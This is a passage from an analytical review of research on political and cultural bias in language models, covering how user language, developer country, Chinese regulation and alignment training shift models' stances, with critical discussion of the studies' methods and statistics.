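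Readiness to agree is a bigger problem for another of the study's tests, the F-scale. Psychologists published this questionnaire in 1950 to measure authoritarian attitudes, with statements such as "An insult to our honor should always be punished." Agreeing with any of the 30 statements used in the study raised a model's authoritarian score. All eight models scored higher in Mandarin, though the difference was statistically significant only for three American models and the French one. A model that was slightly more likely to agree with any statement in Mandarin would also score higher there without being more authoritarian.

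In the last test, the researchers asked each model to name role models for 222 nationalities, without mentioning politics, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the political figures among them. On average, 35.9% of these figures were authoritarian in English and 42.0% in Mandarin. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest share in English, at 32.6%, but reached 43.4% in Mandarin. The names included Bashar al-Assad for Syria. The models often seemed to take "role model" to mean a historically important person, and defining the term more clearly reduced the number of authoritarian figures but did not eliminate them.

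### Companies in the same country

Buyl and colleagues compared Google's Gemini with xAI's Grok, which were at opposite ends of the group of American models. Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Language cannot explain this difference, because both models answered in English. The companies' own choices are a more likely explanation than their country, since both are American and train mainly for English-speaking users.

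De Bie says the models' viewpoints match what people commonly think their creators believe. This fits Gemini and Grok, but few people would have predicted from the companies' reputations that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would be closer to Grok and Meta's closer to Gemini. An employee's or annotator's politics may affect a model's viewpoint less than a decision about which texts to filter or how cautiously to describe public figures.

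The Chinese models also differed from each other. When answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to those associated with economic strategy and central planning. Qwen was also relatively favourable to the United States and Europe, and Wenxiaoyan to China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds mainly for Chinese users and Alibaba for an international market.

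The difference between the two Chinese models may also be partly due to how the researchers accessed them. They used Baidu's own platform for Wenxiaoyan but Together AI, an American hosting company, for Qwen. A provider can filter answers or add instructions without changing the model itself.

Differences between models do not always follow the country where they were built. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) had models choose between following a local custom and allowing someone's personal preference in thousands of situations where the two conflict. In one, a visitor to a family in Afghanistan is about to go outside and would rather leave her hair uncovered.

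Mistral, a French model, followed the custom almost always, more than any other model. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen usually did too, while the American models Llama and GPT were the most willing to allow the preference. OLMo, another American model, was in between. Mistral's result is a reason to doubt that Chinese respect for social norms explains the difference between the Chinese and American models. Most of the models were small, with four to eight billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but larger models showed broadly similar patterns.

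### Whether questionnaires measure a model's politics

Many claims about models' politics come from tests designed for people. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 such tests to 24 chat models, and most tests placed most of the models left of centre. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, pointed out that the tests have their own biases, since someone has to decide where the centre is, and that making a model choose from a list of answers is unlike normal use.

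Forced-choice questions are especially unsuitable for measuring neutrality. An assistant that would explain both sides of the abortion debate to a user has to agree or disagree on the test, and a researcher may then describe it as left-wing or right-wing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues added a neutral option to the F-scale and found no significant change in the scores. This helps, but choosing "neutral" is not the same as giving a balanced answer.

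The wording of the instructions can also affect the result. The Political Compass Test converts people's level of agreement with 62 statements into a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, gave it to four small open models with ten wordings of the instructions. They used analysis of variance, which tests whether groups of scores differ by more than chance would explain. Changing the instructions significantly affected the models' scores, while changing settings such as the randomness of the output made little difference.

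The team then fine-tuned the models on eight datasets, four political and four meant to be politically neutral. With the wording and settings unchanged, fine-tuning changed between 27% (Falcon) and 60% (Mistral) of a model's answers. The neutral datasets had about as much effect as the political ones. For example, 48% of Llama's answers changed after training on OpenR1, one of the neutral datasets, and 46% changed after training on questions and answers about Canadian politics.

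Kamal and colleagues regard this as a reason to doubt the test, because people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulas. But they did not test any people, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people's answers to political surveys are less stable than the comparison suggests.

The fine-tuning result may also reflect a real change that the test detected. Bhatia and colleagues' experiments with ordinary instruction data suggest that neutral fine-tuning may change how a model discusses politics. To check this, researchers would have to compare the models' test scores with their answers to ordinary questions before and after the same training.

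In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The participants completed standard values questionnaires and also explained which values should take priority in particular situations, including ones involving family. Their questionnaire results were only weakly related to these priorities, which could reverse from one subject to another. A model that matches a country's survey answers may therefore still give advice that people there would find inappropriate.

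These objections weaken some findings more than others. A model's exact position on a political compass is the least reliable, because rewording the instructions can change it. A ranking of countries by similarity depends on the measure, the questions and how confidently the model answers. The effect of the user's language is more reliable, because researchers have found it in survey answers, ratings of leaders and free descriptions, using different models and methods. The free descriptions also avoid the objection to forced choices at the most important stage, since a model can write anything about Snowden before it labels the text.

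The finding that American and Chinese models differ on politics concerning China is also fairly well supported, because it does not depend only on measures of attitude. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked models from inside and outside China 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, wrote shorter answers and made more factual errors. These gaps were smaller on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in model quality cannot fully explain them.

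All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between models built in China and the others was larger than the difference between languages. Language mattered more in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' results, but the two studies measured different things. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about particular events in any language, while its broader attitudes still depend on the language it is using.

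### Law, training text and company policy

Chinese law, rather than annotators' values, could explain these refusals. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They also prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or undermines national unity. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based.

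A company can comply with China's Interim Measures by filtering its training text, training the model to refuse, or blocking answers after the model writes them. None of these has to involve annotators, and annotators who are involved may be applying rules they disagree with. The Measures also require companies that label data to write clear labelling rules and train their annotators. The label alone therefore doesn't show whether an annotator in Beijing who rejects an answer about Hong Kong's opposition is expressing her own opinion, following her employer's interpretation of the law, or both.

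Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. A company might have avoided the same subjects without a law, for commercial reasons or because its staff supported the government. But the results fit legal pressure better than a general influence of Chinese values. The Chinese models differed most from the others on subjects that the authorities consider sensitive. In Liu and colleagues' study, which covered subjects such as family, religion and ethics as well as politics, Chinese models answering in English were no closer to Chinese public opinion than American models were.

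Training text can also create national differences without annotators. Buyl and colleagues give the example of YandexGPT, a Russian model that supports only Russian and English, so Russian text probably makes up a larger share of its training data than in a model with many languages. If the Russian texts describe a politician more favourably, the base model can learn that before anyone rates its answers. The alignment team still has some influence, because someone chooses the texts and languages.

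A developer's country reveals little about its annotators' values, and may not even reveal where they live. OpenAI has used contractors in Southeast Asia, and Apple has used contractors in Barcelona. To separate the annotators' influence from other causes of differences between models, researchers would need models that differ only in whose ratings they learned from. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes of the differences they found, because developers had published too little about how they built their models.

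### From different models to relative neutrality

Buyl and colleagues nevertheless write that their findings support the conceptual claim, held by Mouffe and other philosophers, that cultures and ideologies define what counts as neutral. De Bie goes further and says that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", because even a model that presents several viewpoints has to emphasise some things over others.

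Differences among models do not show that all of them are equally biased, any more than disagreement among people shows this about them. If Chinese and American models describe a Hong Kong activist differently, one description may be fairer than the other. The study was not designed to determine which, since the researchers compared models only with one another and deliberately avoided calling any of them neutral.

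Neutrality can also be defined as equal approval, as Stray proposes, although people may reject that definition. By that standard, supporters and opponents of the Hong Kong protests could decide which description of the activist is more neutral, whichever country the model's developer came from.

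## Comparisons of the same model before and after alignment training

Developers of open models often release both a base model and the assistant they trained from it. The two share the same pretraining text and design, so if a researcher asks both the same question in the same language and gets different answers, the likely cause is alignment training. Differences between Qwen and Llama are harder to attribute to alignment training, because Alibaba and Meta chose different pretraining texts as well as different annotators.

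The formula for an answer's probability after preference optimization shows what this comparison measures. Apply it to two answers, A and B, and divide one result by the other. Z cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

log-odds of A after training − log-odds of A before training = [r(A) − r(B)] / β

where the log-odds of A are ln[p(A)/p(B)]. The subtraction removes whatever the model preferred before training, and the remainder depends only on the rewards and on β.

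In practice, the difference between two released versions also includes the effects of the example answers and anything else the alignment team did. A base model is also harder to question than an assistant, because it may give little probability to any of the listed options. A base model that looks neutral may therefore have leanings that the test missed. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), which compares two versions of a large Qwen model, notes that results from a single family of models cannot support a general account of what alignment training does.

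### Early comparisons with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. They compared the models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans, using the same Wasserstein-based score as the study of opinion in 66 countries. These are some of the scores for an OpenAI base model, davinci, and a later model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, text-davinci-003:

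| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The base model was closest to moderates and low-income people, while the trained model was closest to liberals and high-income people. But the trained model matched all of these groups less well than the base model did. It ended up closest to liberals because its match with them fell the least.

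The overall fall occurred because the trained model gave more than 99% of the probability to one option on most questions, whereas people in any group disagree with one another. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, for example, which no large group of Democrats would do. On contentious subjects, its answers were closer to the most common answer among liberals and moderates than to the spread of their opinions. Preference optimization tends to concentrate probabilities in this way.

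The InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and had college degrees, look rather like the liberal, well-educated groups that OpenAI's trained models resembled. Santurkar and colleagues point out the similarity but do not conclude that the contractors caused the shift, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for the models it was selling. Their results also give a reason to doubt that explanation, since both the trained models and the base models, which no contractor had rated, matched older Americans poorly. The poor match therefore existed before training, even though hardly any of the contractors were 65 or older.

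Human feedback did not have the same effect on every company's models. AI21's trained model stayed closest to moderates and people on low incomes, much like its base models. This before-and-after comparison is inexact, because the companies had published incomplete descriptions of their models and AI21's "base" model may already have had some training on instructions.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, extended the comparison to other countries and used better-documented pairs. They put the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in all seven of their chosen countries had answered to four chat models and their base models. For each model, they subtracted its similarity to another country's opinions from its similarity to American opinions. In Meta's Llama 2, alignment training widened this gap from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points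 for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. For Nigeria, the gap went from −2.5 to 3.5, meaning the base model was closer to Nigerian opinion and the chat model to American opinion. The other chat models showed similar trends. The gaps for Brazil, Germany and Australia hardly changed.

After alignment training, the models' similarity to American opinion grew relative to their similarity to opinion in three of the six other countries. The researchers report differences between these similarities, so a wider gap between the United States and Jordan, for example, could mean that a model became more like Americans or less like Jordanians. Human feedback made little difference in Durmus and colleagues' test of an Anthropic model, so the effect is not universal.

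Direct ratings by American annotators cannot fully explain the shift, because people rated the answers for only one of the four chat models, Llama 2 Chat. The developers of the other three, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, used ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4. Zephyr moved in the same direction even though its developers did not hire annotators. American annotators may still have influenced these three models indirectly, by shaping GPT-4.

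Ryan and colleagues also examined whether a reward model's opinions carry over to the model that developers train with it. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, filled in the names of 181 countries as answers, and scored every answer with Starling's reward model. The reward model ranked the United States above every other country except Morocco. Its ranking closely matched Americans' own ranking of the countries included in Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for the 2023 poll. But the Starling chat model did not adopt this ranking, and its preferences stayed close to those of its base model. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that do not come up in the training prompts. A reward model can therefore learn strong opinions that raters share without the assistant expressing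 them.

### A forced choice between countries

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and trained versions of seven open models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters each, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They gave each model short accounts of incidents between two of eight countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. In one account, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. One government blames a navigation error, while the other says the intrusion was deliberate.

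Bladon and Bent cast each country as both aggressor and defender and reversed the order in which they named the two, because a model may seem to favour a country when it is only favouring option A or whichever country is defending its territory. They also asked which country had acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should choose it when asked which country was more justified and avoid it when asked which was less justified. The main results use the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answers usually reversed like this. A looser cut-off that kept 75 scenarios did not change the direction of the effects.

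The researchers measured each model's preference as the log-odds of choosing China over the other country. Zero means no preference, and raising e to the power of the log-odds gives the odds. Asked in English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is odds of 0.86 to 1, or a 46% chance of choosing China. This is not significantly different from an even split. The trained version scored +2.91, which is odds of 18 to 1, or a 95% chance. The paper's abstract calls this an 18-fold shift, but 18 to 1 is the trained version's odds, and the increase from 0.86 to 18 is about 21-fold.

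| Model | Developer | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Odds for China after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba, China | −0.15 | +2.91 | 18 to 1 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu, China | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan, China | −0.25 | +0.17 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI, China | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.49 to 1 |
| Llama 3 | Meta, United States | about −0.2 | −0.96 | 0.38 to 1 |
| Gemma 4 | Google, United States | about −0.25 | −1.01 | 0.36 to 1 |
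| Mistral 7B | Mistral, France | −0.73 | −2.77 | 0.06 to 1 |

(The starting figures for Llama, Gemma and Mistral follow from the ranges and averages that the researchers report.)

Training moved six of the seven models in what Bladon and Bent call their maker's direction, towards China for Chinese companies' models and away from it for Western ones. The exception, Yi, started slightly against China and moved further against it.

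A small majority among a company's raters could produce a shift as large as Qwen's. By the formula above, and ignoring the example answers, a rise of 3.06 with β at 0.1 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.306, which would arise if 58% of raters preferred the answer favourable to China. With β at 0.5, the figure would be 82%. Alibaba has not described Qwen's training in enough detail for anyone to check whether this happened.

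Qwen's preference for China was, on average, as strong on routine subjects such as trade and fishing-zone boundaries as on politically charged ones. It was strongest in disputes over sovereignty (+4.95) and weakest over export controls on technology (+0.54). It was much stronger when China's opponent was Japan or the United States (both above +4.3) than when it was Indonesia (+0.78). When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen rated Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, highest and Bretherland, which sounds English, lowest. Mistral did roughly the opposite. Since no news reports about these invented countries exist, the models were presumably responding to the sound of the names.

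### How far seven families can support the claim

If alignment training moved models at random, each family would have an even chance of moving in its maker's direction. The chance of six or more out of seven doing so would be 8/128, or 6.25%. Including the equally unlikely case of six or more moving the other way doubles this to p = 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Bladon and Bent also ran a t-test, which accounts for how far each model moved, and got p = 0.032. This result depends considerably on GLM, whose released "base" version they suspect had already received some instruction training. They exclude GLM when they describe the base models as close to neutral, and excluding it from the t-test as well raises p to about 0.07.

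The phrase "maker's direction" also covers different kinds of change. GLM moved towards China, but from well below zero to almost exactly neutral, so training removed a bias against China. Baichuan's trained version was not significantly different from neutral. Only Qwen's trained version clearly favoured China. For Western companies, the phrase means only that a model moved against China, whether or not it favours its own country. In English, Mistral's trained model disfavoured France (−1.46, or odds of about 4 to 1 against). It favoured France only in French, and only modestly (+0.45).

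Mistral's figures are the least reliable in the set. The base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 0.04%, and the trained model gave them 9% in English. Because the base model's log-odds compare two answers it would almost never produce, the apparent size of Mistral's shift, the largest among the Western models, deserves little weight.

Bladon and Bent also let the trained models write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, which is closer to how people use them. Qwen then chose China and its opponents almost equally often. It tended to pick whichever country was option B and write reasons in that country's favour, arguing for China in one version of a scenario and for Indonesia in its mirror image. Its answer probabilities still favoured China, but the odds had fallen from 18 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. GLM, by contrast, was neutral without reasoning and about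 12 to 1 against China with it. For most models, reasoning changed the size of the preference but not its direction. A user who asks Qwen to reason before answering would therefore see a much weaker preference for China.

When the researchers told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible whichever countries were involved, the effect also shrank but did not disappear. On the question of who was more justified, Qwen's log-odds fell from 3.09 to 1.37, leaving 44% of the effect. On the question of who was less justified, they went from −3.11 to −1.99, leaving 64%. The paper reports that more than half of the effect remained, which is true of the second question and of the average (54%), but not of the first question. In odds, Qwen's preference fell from 22:1 to about 4:1 on the first question and 7:1 on the second.

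Bladon and Bent do not know whether supervised fine-tuning, preference training, safety training or data selection caused the shifts, because the companies have not published enough information. They also cannot say whether any company wanted its model to favour a country, or whether the preference was a side effect of training the model to be helpful or to refuse less often. It is also possible that the base models already had these preferences and that training only made them answer in a form that the test could measure. The Qwen base model is evidence against this, because it gave almost all its probability to the two options and still showed no preference. The other model families provide weaker evidence.

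The paper's title is therefore too strong. Alignment training also uses data, and the researchers didn't know who wrote or rated it. Their results are good evidence that something Alibaba did after pretraining changed how Qwen treats China, but this comparison can't show whether the cause was an annotator's opinion, a manager's instruction, an attempt to comply with Chinese law or a batch of machine-written examples.

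Other before-and-after comparisons do not show models dividing by country. Borah and colleagues, who had models choose between a local custom and a personal preference, also tested the base versions of several models. Training made Llama (American) and, to a smaller extent, Qwen (Chinese) more likely to allow the preference, while it made DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French) more likely to follow the custom.

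### One model at every stage

Bladon and Bent suggest finding out which stage of training matters by testing a model whose developers have released a version from each stage. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) did this with Olmo 3, though they asked about policies rather than countries. They used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They put each statement to the model in many wordings and calculated how consistently the model supported or opposed eight kinds of policy.

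The base version's answers already favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and opposed stricter limits on migration. Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization changed the strength of the model's stances but not their direction, so the leaning on these subjects did not come from alignment training.

The researchers also classified samples of the training documents. The main pretraining data contained 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio was 6.28 in the fine-tuning examples and 4.46 in the preference data, although fewer than 3% of the documents in either set clearly leaned left or right. Both sets were assembled to teach general skills, yet their political content was more skewed to the left than that of the pretraining data.

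Ceron and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 or more between Olmo 3's stances and those in the training data for each stage. The figure is based on only eight policy areas. The datasets all lean the same way on these, so the model's stances would correlate with any of the datasets, whichever one had influenced it. The researchers say that the correlation does not establish a cause.

Their findings are compatible with Bladon and Bent's. Ordinary web text may express fairly consistent views on welfare and migration but contain little that would lead a model to side with China over Canada in a made-up airspace dispute. If so, alignment training could more easily create a preference about countries than reverse one about welfare. The training method may also matter. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that training base models on known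 mixtures of opinion exaggerated the imbalance, to a degree that depended on the method. In *Value Drifts*, supervised fine-tuning set most of a model's stances.

### Training towards two-sided answers

Alignment training can also make a model more even-handed. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". The base model usually continued in a partisan voice, and the side it took varied with the prompt. It wrote that abortion access should be a right, that Donald Trump's presidency had been a disaster for the environment, and that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, would be a disaster for the American people. The trained model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and summarised the arguments for and against. It described Medicare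 for All and listed key aspects of Trump's presidency. On a non-political prompt about cooking a steak, both versions gave similar advice.

Tam also measured the change inside the model. While a language model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers at each of its layers. Tam took 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and found the direction in one layer of the trained model that best separated Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. How far a prompt's representation lies along that direction is its partisan score:

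score = h · w

where h is the list of numbers for the prompt, w is the direction, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Positive scores are on the Republican side and negative ones on the Democratic side.

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |

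The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average, fell more than threefold. One extreme prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, produced the base model's highest score. Without it, the base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, and the spread would still have narrowed almost threefold.

These scores may not show a narrowing of partisanship. Tam derived the direction from the trained model and applied it to both models, and warns that the base model's scores therefore should not be read as Republican or Democratic. The trained model also begins many of its answers in the same formal, list-making style, and used far fewer of the internal features that Tam tracked (244, compared with 706 in the base model). Its representations may therefore have become more alike in general, and the same narrowing might appear along a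 direction unrelated to politics. The text that the two versions wrote is better evidence of a change in neutrality than the scores are.

Tam also finds that the trained model still contains the partisan structure, so only its default output is neutral.

These results seem to contradict the many studies that place trained models on the left. Tam attributes the difference to those studies' use of forced-choice questions. This may explain part of the shift towards liberals in OpenAI's models, but not why forced answers so often fall on the same side. A researcher could test the explanation by giving one pair of models both open prompts and forced choices on the same issues.

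There is some evidence that training increases neutrality in other models too. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries, translated them into English where necessary, and asked models whether they supported or opposed each one. The models could also answer "neutral" or "not sure". In three matched pairs, neutral answers became more common after training:

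| Model | Neutral answers before | Neutral answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Neutral answers increased in one Chinese model family and two American ones, and the posts came from politicians in many countries. But even the trained models gave a neutral answer less than a quarter of the time. Whether more neutral answers make a model fairer also depends on whose posts they are about. If a model opposed posts from both the government and the opposition, and then became neutral only about the government's, it would be less balanced than before.

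### Whether the centre is an American one

Tam's scale runs between the language of Republicans and Democrats in the US Congress, with zero between the two. If the parties agreed on a military alliance, a text praising it could score near the middle even though people in other countries bitterly dispute the alliance. The scale has no place for positions that neither party holds.

The trained model's scores average 0.169 rather than zero, which is further towards the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, at 0.080. Llama's answers are nevertheless balanced, so the scale must be measuring something besides political content. Tam traces about two-thirds of the offset to a constant that reflects the congressional tweets as a whole. Much of the rest comes from a feature that responds to numbered points, citations and formal language, which happened to be more common in Republicans'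 tweets. The scale therefore partly measures how members of Congress write, and it cannot be used to locate the model's political centre.

Many of Tam's prompts concern American institutions and disputes, and the trained model divides the arguments much as American news coverage does. For Medicare for All, a two-sided summary suits a country where the parties disagree about public health insurance. In a country that has had universal coverage for decades, few people would consider whether to keep it an open question, and a summary that gave equal space to abolishing it might look like advocacy. An American framing is reasonable for that prompt because it names an American proposal. A prompt about healthcare that mentioned no country would better test whose disputes the model treats as normal.

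Tam also read the answers and judged them balanced. Stray's standard would require asking Democrats and Republicans whether the summaries fairly include their views, and asking people in other countries the same about questions that divide them. The results could differ, because an alignment team in California knows what supporters and opponents of abortion rights would each want an answer to include, but may know much less about the sides in a dispute abroad.

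Some trained models are not neutral between the sides in foreign disputes. Osman and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 42% of posts by Russian opposition politicians and opposed 2%, whereas it supported 4% of the ruling party's posts and opposed 17%. Many people would say that a good model should respond this way, because the ruling party's posts defended an invasion or repeated falsehoods. People who give that reason are judging the model by accuracy or justice, and have decided that it should not be neutral between these two sides.

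Meta's models appear in both main comparisons. After alignment training, Llama 3.1 presented both sides of American disputes, while its predecessor, Llama 3, moved against China when it had to choose between countries. The tests differed in format as well as subject, and Llama 3 assigned only 55% of its probability to the two permitted answers, so the contrast may come from how the researchers asked. The same contrast would also appear if Meta had trained its models to be fair to the sides its own staff and annotators recognise, and had given little thought to the others.

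## Experiments that change the feedback or the starting model

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant shows the combined effect of everything the developer did in between. To isolate the raters' effect, researchers have to train models themselves, replacing the raters and keeping the rest of the training the same. They can also keep the ratings and change the example answers or the starting model. University teams have tried each of these, though with smaller models and less data than a large company would use.

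### Same recipe, different raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues changed the raters in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). They recruited 1,095 people, almost all living in the United States or Germany, through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person read five chatbot replies and rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that each reply was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotyped and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies.

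All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are stupid. A small open model without safety filtering generated the replies. For some replies, the researchers told the model to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or someone promoting equality, so the replies differed in values as well as style. People disagreed about the same reply 85% of the time.

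Some of the disagreement followed group lines. The paper's abstract reports that men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did, and that conservatives and Black participants gave ratings 27.9% and 44% higher for emotional awareness than liberals and White participants did. These percentages are changes in odds, which sound larger than the corresponding changes in people's answers:

| Group | Compared with | Quality | Odds ratio | If 50% of the comparison group agree, share of this group who agree |
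|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.821 | 45% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.271 | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.436 | 59% |

(The abstract's 27.9% for conservatives is the figure for sensitivity. For emotional awareness, it is 27.1%.)

The researchers then trained a separate model on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. They paired replies that people had rated better on the quality in question with replies rated worse, and trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization. They repeated this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as present (1) or absent (0).

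| Raters | Quality | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal rather than conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White rather than Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female rather than male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

The first figure means about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. All three differences were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the seven models. Training on ratings of one quality had no detectable effect on the other. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more emotionally aware than those trained on men's.

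### Why generous raters produced lower scores

Conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Ali and colleagues say only that the groups evaluate harm and emotional quality differently.

Part of the explanation is that direct preference optimization learns from comparisons, so a rater's general generosity cancels out. Suppose a strict rater gives three replies 4, 3 and 1 for emotional awareness. A rater who adds one point to each score gives 5, 4 and 2, which keeps the same order and produces the same training pairs. Generosity begins to matter when scores reach the maximum of 5. A rater who wanted to add two points would have to give 5, 5 and 3, and the model would no longer learn that the first reply is better than the second. Generous raters may therefore teach a model to avoid cold replies without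 teaching it to prefer very warm ones.

The groups may also mean different things by emotional awareness. More than a fifth of the "emotionally aware" ratings were paired with a "toxic" rating for the same reply. In one sample exchange, a user rages about a man who killed a little girl, and the model answers with a list of tortures he deserves. One rater could think this reply recognises the user's anger, while another could think it fails to handle that anger. If the two raters belong to different groups, the models trained on each group's ratings will learn different things from the same reply.

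Differences in how consistently each group rated are a less likely explanation. Black participants agreed with one another about toxicity more than White participants did (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 against 0.35), and agreement was the same among women as among men (0.38). Only the political comparison fits this explanation, since liberals agreed with one another slightly more than conservatives did (0.39 against 0.33). The researchers did not report agreement figures for emotional awareness.

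Which model scored higher also depends on the scorer, GPT-4o-mini, whose standard for emotional awareness comes from OpenAI's training. A model could score higher because its raters' idea of emotional awareness resembled OpenAI's. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but two people can't represent all the groups in the study. If Black participants had judged the final answers, they might have preferred the model trained on Black participants' ratings. The experiment is evidence that the models differed, but calling one better requires accepting GPT-4o-mini's standard.

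### Group differences or chance differences

Even the existence of a group effect is less certain than the p-values suggest. Each participant rated only five replies, and the two groups in a comparison did not rate exactly the same ones. The study's 138 Black participants supplied 690 ratings of each quality. If the researchers drew the replies at random and matched these with 690 ratings from White participants, only about a third of the replies in one set would also appear in the other. The models could then differ partly because they were trained on different replies. The comparison between women and men is less affected, because each group was large enough to cover about three-quarters of the replies.

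Using seven models does not solve the problem, since all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings. A useful control would be to divide the raters into two groups at random, train a model on each group's ratings and compare the models. If random groups often produced toxicity scores 0.035 apart, the difference between the women's and men's models would be weak evidence of an effect of gender. The evidence would be much stronger if the models from random groups were nearly identical. Ali and colleagues do not report such a test.

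The choice of models also limits the result. All seven were "uncensored" versions, modified to refuse less, and their toxicity had plenty of room to fall. Two of them got about a quarter of the questions right on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is what guessing would achieve. Raters might have a smaller effect on an assistant that already avoids insults, or a larger one on a model capable of learning finer distinctions.

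### How the researchers combined the ratings

The same team also kept the raters fixed and changed how it handled their disagreements. These figures show how much each method lowered toxicity compared with the untrained models:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | −0.158 |
| Pick one rater at random | −0.146 |
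| Keep only unanimous replies | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did, which is more than twice the 0.035 effect of replacing male raters with female ones. Both figures compare two trained models. The 0.242 figure is not comparable with them because it compares a trained model with an untrained one.

The rating scale and the training method also affected toxicity. Training on the five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.044 more than training on ratings reduced to agree or disagree. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization lowered toxicity by 0.139 more than group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and trains the model towards those that score above the group's average.

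Ali and colleagues take the advantage of keeping every rating as evidence that disagreement is informative and that majority voting suppresses minority views. The amount of data may explain some of the advantage. Keeping every rating leaves 5,475 ratings, taking the most common rating for each reply leaves 1,761, and keeping only the unanimous replies leaves roughly 260. But averaging also leaves one rating per reply, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

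Majority voting was also unusually weak in this study. With about three raters per reply and five possible answers, there was often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. This would explain why majority voting did little better than picking one rater. Averaging three ratings keeps more of what the raters said, whichever group they belong to.

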